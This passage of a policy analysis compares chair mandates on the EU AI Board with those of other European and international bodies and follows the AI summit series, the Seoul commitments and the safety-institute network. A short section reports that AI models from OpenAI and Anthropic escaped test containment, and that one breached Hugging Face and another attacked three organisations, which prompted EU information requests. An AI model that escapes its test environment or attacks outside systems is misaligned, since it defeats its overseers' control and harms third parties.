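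The European Data Protection Board is the body most similar to the AI Board, because it too brings together national authorities that apply one EU law. Its first chair, Andrea Jelinek of Austria, served from 2018 to 2023. In August 2020 the Irish authority opened an inquiry into Meta's transfers of Facebook data to the United States. In April 2023 the board decided that Ireland must impose a fine, and in May Ireland announced one of €1.2 billion. Although Jelinek was chair throughout, the case took 33 months, because the Irish authority set the pace until the others objected to its draft decision. The board's influence came from its power to overrule a national authority by a vote of its members.

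Europe's financial supervisors once had a system much like the AI Board's new one. Before 2011, three committees of national supervisors coordinated supervision of banks, securities markets and insurers, and each elected a chair from among its members, usually for two years. The committees could issue guidance but could not make a national supervisor follow it. After the financial crisis, a group of experts under Jacques de Larosière, a former head of the International Monetary Fund, recommended stronger bodies. In January 2011, three EU authorities with full-time chairs, more staff and some binding powers replaced the committees.

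So much changed at once that the effect of the longer mandates can't be isolated. One episode suggests their limits. In April 2019 the national supervisors who vote in the banking authority rejected a draft finding that the Danish and Estonian authorities had broken EU law in supervising Danske Bank, whose Estonian branch had handled huge sums of suspicious money. The authority was between permanent chairs, but the chair had no vote in any case. If the supervisors were reluctant to condemn colleagues, a longer mandate for the chair would not have changed that. The AI Board's members could be just as reluctant if one of their own authorities neglected a dangerous product.

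FATF kept its rotating presidency, but in 2019 ministers agreed to double the president's term to two years, starting in July 2020. Its work had stayed consistent under one-year terms. Teams of experts evaluate each country's defences against money laundering, and FATF had six presidents in the first six years of the round of evaluations that began in 2014. Every team used the same published method, and a permanent secretariat in Paris supported them.

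BEREC has the shortest term in the table and perhaps the smoothest handover. Its chair normally serves as vice-chair in the year before and the year after, so one regulator helps lead the body for three years but chairs it for only one. This resembles an EU trio, except that the vice-chair holds an office rather than just sharing a programme. The AI Board could copy this arrangement with little effort by electing each chair a year early.

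Powers, staff and a common method seem to matter more than the length of the chair's term in all these bodies, though this judgement rests on a handful of cases that differ in many ways. If it is right, the AI Board would gain more from an agreed method for judging how national authorities apply the Act than from a longer term for its chair.

### The case against a long mandate

A two-year chair serves four times as long as a six-month one, which gives companies more time to win the chair over. Article 14 of the 2024 rules requires outside experts and observers to declare interests that might compromise their independence, but does not require this of people who represent public authorities. That gap was small when each chair ran two meetings. It would be sensible to close it now, especially if the chair comes from a country whose government is trying to attract an AI company or owns part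 of one.

Capture is not much of a danger while the chair controls so little. But the changes that would let an elected chair stand up to the AI Office, such as giving the chair control of the agenda, would also make the position a more attractive target for capture. Austria's plan had both this benefit and this drawback.

A long mandate also prolongs a poor choice. Ashton's lack of interest in defence missions lasted for years, whereas a rotating chair would have passed to another government within months. A Board chair with no interest in advanced AI used to leave after two meetings but could now stay for eight. Expertise also goes out of date. Someone elected in 2027 for knowing the Act's compliance rules may be a poor guide to the models of early 2029.

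Small states may lose their turns as chair. Six-month terms would have let every member chair the Board within 13.5 years, whereas a full round would take 54 years with two-year terms and no second mandates. Elections could also favour countries that can spare a senior official who knows AI well. The data protection board gives some reassurance, since its first two chairs came from Austria and Finland, neither among the EU's largest members.

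The Board will also lose its automatic link to the Council. When Cyprus chaired both, it could tell the Board about the Digital Omnibus a week after winning its mandate, and report the members' concerns to the Council. If the Commission proposes a second postponement in 2027, Lithuania or Greece will chair the Council, while the Board's chair may come from any member state. The Board can invite the presidency to report, but someone will have to arrange it.

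These would be serious objections to a long mandate for a chair who controlled the Council's timetable. They look manageable for the AI Board because the AI Office and the members can work around a weak chair. Two years seems a reasonable length, and any extension should probably wait until the Board has seen how its chairs use the time.

### Cases the chair does not decide

The EU's first enforcement action against developers of advanced AI has come during this reform. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Anthropic said that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. The AI Office's powers to investigate and fine developers of general-purpose models took effect on 2 August.

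In October the European Commission sent both companies requests for information, which Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called the first test of the rules. It asked about every time a model had breached containment, whether any breach had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessment and security. The Act's scientific panel of independent experts, appointed in June, contributed some of the questions, according to the Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission might open formal investigations that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the replies.

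Ireland held the chair of both the Council and the AI Board throughout, and both companies run their European business through subsidiaries in Dublin. Ireland therefore had as strong a national interest in these cases as any chair is likely to have, but chairing gave it no part in the decisions that mattered. The Commission decides whether to ask for information, open an investigation or impose a fine of up to 3% of a company's yearly sales, and the company can challenge a fine before the EU's Court of Justice. The Digital Omnibus concentrated this power further by centralising enforcement of the general-purpose AI rules in the AI Office, as McCann FitzGerald's *Keeping Pace with the AI Act* notes.

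The Board does have one formal role. Under Article 92 of the Act, the AI Office must consult it before evaluating a model itself. A hostile chair could not use this to delay an evaluation for long, because under the 2024 rules the deadline for a written opinion could be as short as five working days, and silence counted as agreement. A majority of members could demand a meeting on the matter, but the AI Office then had to call it as soon as possible.

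The handover should make little difference. Ireland's turn as chair ends on 31 December, and the Board is not due to meet under its new rules until March. A Council file would probably lose several weeks in such a handover, but the same officials will be reading the companies' replies in January as in December.

The hardest question in the case is whether the Act covers the incidents at all. Lawyers dispute this because the Act exempts research and the incidents happened during tests, as Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. According to Bloomberg's sources, the Commission could still treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment. The answer will shape what the AI Office can do about later escapes from test environments. It will come from the Commission's lawyers and perhaps the Court, regardless of who chairs the Board.

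The AI Office is independent of the Board's chair but still exposed to political pressure. It belongs to the Commission department that also promotes Europe's AI industry, and the Commission has to consider trade relations with the United States, where both companies are based. A case can lapse for reasons that are never made public. The Board cannot order the AI Office to continue a case, but it can ask for an explanation, and a chair who stays for two years is better placed to keep asking. If the Commission let both cases lapse in the spring of 2028, an elected chair would by then have had about five meetings to raise them, and could require the AI Office to call a sixth.

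## AI summits and networks whose hosts change

The international AI summits have no equivalent of the AI Office, which keeps its staff, files and power to fine companies when the AI Board changes its chair. Since 2023, each host government has organised its summit mainly with its own officials, so nobody has the job of following up on promises made at earlier summits.

### From "safety" to "impact"

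| Summit | Official name | Themes | Main texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | AI Safety Summit | Safety of the most advanced AI | Bletchley Declaration, from 28 countries and the EU |
| Seoul, May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit | Safety, innovation and inclusivity | Seoul Declaration, from a smaller group of leaders, and the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, from 16 companies |
| Paris, February 2025 | AI Action Summit | Public interest AI, the future of work, innovation, trust and global governance | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, from about 60 countries but not the United States or Britain |
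| New Delhi, February 2026 | AI Impact Summit | Seven "pillars", including skills, access, science and energy efficiency | New Delhi Declaration, from 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund |
| Geneva, June 2027 | Geneva AI Summit | "Bridging Innovation and Trust" | None yet |

Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025), in the policy memo *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, observe that each summit's focus has largely followed its host's national priorities. Britain, for example, wanted to discuss the dangers of the most capable models, and its summit did so. It invited 27 other countries, including China and the United States, as well as the EU. Ministers signed a declaration on the first day, and on the second a smaller group of leaders agreed a statement on safety testing.

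South Korea added innovation and inclusivity to the agenda in Seoul but kept the guest list and the separate sessions for ministers and leaders. Britain was still one of the organisers, which probably helped maintain this continuity.

France widened the agenda much more. Only one of its five workstreams, on trust, covered safety, and it covered other subjects too. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a critical account from the London think tank RUSI, says that the organisers put the discussion of the International AI Safety Report in a back room and that speakers told delegates they could dismiss existential risk as science fiction. RUSI also cites a report in The Times that the United States had insisted that the statement not mention existential risk, the environment or the United Nations. The final statement covered sustainability and the UN's work anyway, and the United States did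 not sign it. Britain also refused to sign, partly because it wanted more on national security.

The change in Paris was only partly due to the host. Donald Trump had returned to office three weeks earlier, so any host would have had to deal with a new American position. But France had chosen its five workstreams before he took office, so the summit's breadth was its own decision.

India had co-chaired the Paris summit, and it broadened the series further as host. The Delhi summit lasted five days and was the first in the Global South (Nolan, 2026, *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). The *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (Embassy of India, Belgrade, 2026) uses the word "voluntary" ten times and never uses "safety". The signatories merely "take note" of an initiative six times. This wording made the declaration easy to sign, and the United States, Britain,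 China, Russia, Iran and Israel all endorsed it.

Switzerland has already changed its plans for the Geneva summit. In February 2026 its president, Guy Parmelin, said the summit would focus on international law and commonly accepted global rules, according to BOOM's *Swiss President Announces Geneva As 2027 AI Impact Summit Host*. By August the government had settled on two other priorities, AI as a driver of prosperity and its "trustworthy, responsible and safe use". The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) adds that this framework should stay open to new developments. Safety is back in the wording, but a host could meet that priority without discussing advanced models.

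Preparations for successive summits at least overlap. Swiss officials worked closely with India before Switzerland confirmed its offer to host, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *AI Summit 2027* (2026). Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026) reports that Switzerland will work with the United Arab Emirates, the host for 2028. Swiss ministries are preparing the Geneva summit under Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the physics laboratory CERN, on a budget of about 6 million Swiss francs. There is no indication that this team will continue after the summit. The Swiss Federal Council promises in *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) that sponsors will have no influence over the agenda.

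The gaps between summits are also getting longer. Fewer than seven months separated Bletchley from Seoul, while 16 months will separate Delhi from Geneva. At METR's older doubling rate, the time horizon of the best models would have roughly doubled between Bletchley and Seoul. At the current rate, it would grow about 22-fold between Delhi and Geneva, so leaders in Geneva will probably be discussing quite different models from those discussed in Delhi.

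### What became of the Seoul commitments

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments were the most concrete result of the first two summits. Each company committed to publish a safety framework before the summit in France. The framework had to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable and explain how the company would stay below them. If a company could not stay below them, it would not develop or deploy the model. The first 16 companies came from North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia, including China, and four more joined later.

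METR, which also tracks these documents, counted 12 published frameworks by December 2025. Mistral and China's Zhipu were among the companies without one. Anthropic and OpenAI had published theirs in 2023, and Google DeepMind a few days before the Seoul summit, so the commitments made there can have prompted at most nine. They probably prompted several of those, since Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and the Emirati company G42 all published theirs in the week before the Paris summit or on its opening day.

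France, the next host, had little interest in the commitments, but the date of its summit still served as a deadline. No later summit has set a new deadline, even for companies that missed the first.

Nonprofits checked whether companies had kept the promise. xAI published only a draft on the day the Paris summit opened and promised a final version within three months. The Midas Project, a watchdog, pointed out that the company had missed that deadline, and xAI finished the document in August 2025. SaferAI, a French nonprofit, scored the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The best framework scored 35% and the worst 8%. Those scores depend on how demanding the criteria are, and a new field could hardly match an industry like aviation within two years. Still, they show that the number of published documents is a poor measure of whether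 companies have kept the promise.

Neither METR nor SaferAI can make a company answer. The summit hosts could at least ask publicly, but they mostly did not. In the Paris statement, governments commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted the voluntary commitments from them, but did not ask who had complied. The Delhi declaration does not mention Seoul. The summit series has so far failed the test of substance, because the promise disappeared from its texts and no host announced a change of policy or gave a reason.

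The commitments have lasted better outside the summit series. Velasco and colleagues point out that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models built on them. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter must write a framework and give it to the AI Office, which has powers over developers that no summit host has.

France returned to the subject in November 2026, 21 months after its summit. Emmanuel Macron, the French president, gathered about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, mostly by video. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the Seoul commitments among the efforts it builds on. The full text, in the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), commits developers to having ways to shut a model down, including during training and internal use, and to supporting independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate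 to the risk". Governments and companies agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format.

The Paris Call goes further than Seoul in some respects, since Seoul did not ask companies for shutdown mechanisms. It is harder to check, though, because few outsiders can tell whether a shutdown mechanism works, while anyone could see in February 2025 whether a company had published a framework. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, notes that it contains no shared risk limits and reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks it is too weak. Only five of the original 16 Seoul companies signed: Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Google and Meta did not, and neither did the United States, although its Treasury secretary took part in the discussion.

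Sources disagree even on who signed the declaration, though keeping such a list is one of the simplest jobs a secretariat does. Stanciuc counted six states and ten companies. The Dutch government's list adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but omits the Japanese developer Sakana AI. According to Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026), the declaration remains open to new signatories, which would explain the extra states but not the missing company.

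Two former hosts are thus doing more for the subject in 2026 than the current one. When it takes over the G20 presidency in 2027, Britain plans to put AI at the top of the agenda and advance work on international standards, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026). The escapes of AI agents from test environments that summer may have done more to prompt the French initiative than any sense of duty to the summit series. Without the escapes, perhaps nobody would have returned to the Seoul commitments.

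### Host, staff and agenda

Velasco and colleagues wrote their memo just before the Paris summit to prevent this sort of drift. They compared several ways of running each part of the series and recommended a mixture.

| Element | Options | Recommendation in January 2025 | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of host | Fixed rotation, bidding, turns by region, or joint hosting | Regions take turns, and leading AI countries within the region bid two years ahead | Hosts announced to 2028, still by informal agreement |
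| Secretariat | The host's own team, a small core team that stays on, or a formal permanent body | A small core team, with extra staff from each host | Each host's own team |
| Agenda | The host alone, parallel workstreams, three hosts with a joint plan, or a steering committee | A committee sets the agenda on advanced AI over several years, and the host sets the rest | The host |
| Timing | Annual summits or a looser schedule | Annual summits with technical and ministerial meetings in between | 16 months between Delhi and Geneva |

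The recommendations are built around two tracks. In the first, a core group of governments would work with the leading AI companies on advanced AI, and in the second, a much larger group would discuss AI in the public interest. The host could shape the broader discussions without displacing the work on advanced models. The previous, current and next hosts would also form a "troika" to pass on what they had learned.

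The proposed joint plan for three hosts copies the EU's trio, including its length of 18 months. That length suited the early summits, since all three from Bletchley to Paris fell within 15 months. India, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates will need at least 22 months to hold theirs, so an 18-month plan would expire before the third summit. The EU's experience with trios is also a reason to expect only modest results from such a plan.

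The eligibility rule could also exclude a well-suited host. Only core group members may host, and the memo's list of 16 possible members omits Switzerland. Yet the memo argues that hosts should be neutral places where rival AI powers are willing to meet, and Geneva fits that description better than almost any city in the 16 listed. Letting the core group choose a host from any country would avoid the problem.

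*The Future of the AI Summit Series: One Year Later* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, July 2026) found growing participation but the same informal governance, host-driven agendas and ad hoc secretariat. It repeated the case for two tracks, more durable staff and technical meetings between summits. A year earlier, *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, was more optimistic, describing a shift from ad hoc gatherings to a more structured, recurring process. Both descriptions are partly right, because governments now know who will host two summits ahead but not what the agenda will be.

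The argument for a narrower remit predates both updates. Before the Paris summit, Velasco pointed out in *The AI Summit Series*, an article for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, that no other major forum concentrated on advanced AI. Senior people already have the G7, the G20, Davos and several UN events, and will skip a summit that offers nothing distinct. Those who come cannot engage deeply with five workstreams. A broad agenda also burdens hosts with small administrations, because each new host has to keep track of a growing number of declarations on unrelated subjects. Velasco wanted the agenda to stay close to the work of the national AI safety institutes, which could supply the expertise.

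Velasco led all three of these papers, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. The case against a narrow remit also deserves more consideration than AI safety specialists usually give it. Velasco concedes that a wider agenda gives neglected issues more attention and lets people discuss how they connect. The 2025 memo goes further and credits the loose format with much of the early success. A head of government who can shape a summit will put political effort into it, which gives the host's negotiators leverage to win promises from others. A fixed agenda might give the series excellent continuity but leave it without important participants.

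Legitimacy matters as well. A small group of rich countries can't easily claim to speak for the world about a technology that will affect everyone, and a government with no AI developers has little reason to attend a meeting solely about them. India brought in far more countries than Britain had, but the resulting text required nothing of them, though the wider guest list may not be the reason. The Americans' reluctance at Paris shows that one powerful government alone can weaken a declaration.

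The two-track idea is a sensible answer to this, provided that the first track has its own staff. Otherwise the host will put its best people on the part that carries its name and attracts publicity, and the work on advanced AI could be sidelined again. The cheapest option is probably the core team in the memo, which would need only a few people to record commitments, ask companies about their progress and publish the answers before each summit. A formal secretariat could do more, but members would have to agree where to put it. The memo notes that China might not trust one inside the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich economies, because China isn't a member.

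### A network without its chair

The institutes that Velasco wanted to place at the centre of the summits have also changed leaders. Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States set up the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. The network grew out of a statement of intent from the Seoul summit, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources. Its members compare methods for testing advanced models and run joint tests.

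The United States was the first chair. Elizabeth Kelly, the director of the American institute, left early in 2025 after the change of administration, and nobody replaced her as chair. Goo (2025), in *Oliver Ilott, Director of UK’s AISI, Elected as Next Chair*, reports that the United States nevertheless kept its status as the chairing country. The directors raised the problem at the Paris summit, and the members elected Oliver Ilott of Britain's AI Security Institute in Vancouver in July. His term was due to start in November, about nine months after Kelly left.

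Kelly's departure followed an election in one member state, so rotation didn't cause this vacancy. Any body that ties its chair to one person in one government is open to the same problem. The EU's system is less vulnerable, because the country holding the presidency replaces an official who resigns. The network also had a chairing country, but no one there filled the post.

Meanwhile, South Korea's institute was still working with Britain and Singapore on tests of AI agents, defences against deepfakes and how models behave in different languages. These projects needed two or three willing institutes and no chair. It was harder for the whole network to agree. In Vancouver the Americans proposed replacing "Safety" in its name with "Standards" and the British proposed "Security", each to match their own renamed institute. Japan, Singapore and South Korea wanted to keep "Safety".

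In December 2025, in San Diego, the members settled on the name International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which avoids all three disputed words. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* also announced that Britain had become "Network Coordinator". By then an interim director, Adam Beaumont, had replaced Ilott at the British institute. Because the role belonged to Britain, the change of director did not leave it vacant, whereas Kelly's departure had.

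The narrower name means somewhat narrower work, since measuring what a model can do is a smaller task than judging whether it is safe to release. But the members had mostly been doing measurement already, and the focus on measurement gave the American institute a reason to stay. According to NIST (2026), the US standards agency to which it belongs, the institute hosted the San Diego meeting and will "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. A more ambitious network might well have had to do without the United States.

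Results have been slow but cumulative. According to the AI Security Institute's summary, members meeting in San Diego increasingly agreed on the principles of evaluation but left open how to test a whole AI system and not just the model inside it. By the time they met again in Seoul in July 2026, they had a first document on best practice (AI Security Institute, 2026).

The network usually meets alongside the big machine-learning conferences, which its researchers would attend anyway, so its calendar doesn't depend on a government wanting to host. It held at least five meetings between November 2024 and July 2026, while leaders held two summits. Its link with the summits has weakened. The earlier hosts Britain, South Korea and France belong to the network, but India, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates, the hosts from Delhi to 2028, have no institute in it. The 2025 memo warned that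 tying a summit too closely to the network would put off China and other outsiders.

### The parts that stay in place

Governments at Bletchley also commissioned a scientific report on the risks of advanced AI, which has fared better than anything else from that summit. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, has chaired it throughout. Britain's AI Security Institute provides its secretariat, and about 30 countries nominate experts to advise the writers. An interim version came out before the Seoul summit, the first full International AI Safety Report before Paris, and the second before Delhi.

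France could give the report little prominence at its summit but could not stop the work or rewrite the findings. Each edition updates the last, so officials have a common account of what models can do and how strong the evidence is, even when leaders are discussing something else. The report preserves knowledge from one host to the next about as well as any document in this field could. It makes no policy recommendations, so it can't be used to hold anyone to a promise. It also depends heavily on one government and one chair, and no treaty obliges another country to take over if Britain stops funding it.

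The G7, a group of seven large rich democracies, changes its presidency every January and has no permanent secretariat. In 2023, under Japan's presidency, its members launched the Hiroshima AI Process and agreed a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Italy, which held the presidency in 2024, worked with the OECD on a questionnaire that companies could use to report how they apply the code. The OECD opened it for submissions in February 2025, during Canada's presidency, and about 20 organisations responded in the first round.

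The G7 leaders' statement on AI under Canada's presidency that year was mostly about adoption and prosperity. France took another approach in June 2026, bringing AI company executives into a formal session with the leaders at Evian. Kirton (2026), in *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance*, counts this as only the second such session in the group's 52 years, after one with internet companies in 2011, also under a French presidency.

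Four G7 presidencies each did something different with AI, but the questionnaire continued because the OECD's staff ran it. Companies answer the same questions whoever chairs the G7, so readers can compare firms and, if firms keep answering, compare years. The OECD does not verify the answers, and a company with something to hide can decline to take part. The United States, which has the presidency in 2027, could ignore the Hiroshima process without ending the questionnaire, as long as OECD members let the staff keep running it.

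In August 2025, after the summits had begun, the United Nations General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. In February 2026, over American objections, it appointed the panel's members to three-year terms, so they will serve through the Delhi, Geneva and Emirati summits. The panel reports to the Dialogue every year and so has a fixed audience, whereas the International AI Safety Report had to find one again with each new summit host.

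The first Dialogue opened in Geneva on 6 July 2026, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026) reports that it drew several thousand people from more than 170 countries, about twice as many countries as endorsed the Delhi declaration. The UN can keep the Dialogue going because it has staff, a budget and a resolution that schedules the next meeting, in New York in 2027. That secures attention to AI in general, but discussion of advanced models has to compete for time with the other concerns of 170 governments, as it did in Paris and Delhi. The Dialogue also has no power to make companies do anything.

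In November 2026 António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, urged governments to create a global framework for AI safety within a year (Euronews, *Guterres presse les États de créer en un an un cadre mondial*, 2026). Guterres leaves office on 31 December, so his successor will have to press for it during most of that year, starting with the governments meeting in Geneva in June.
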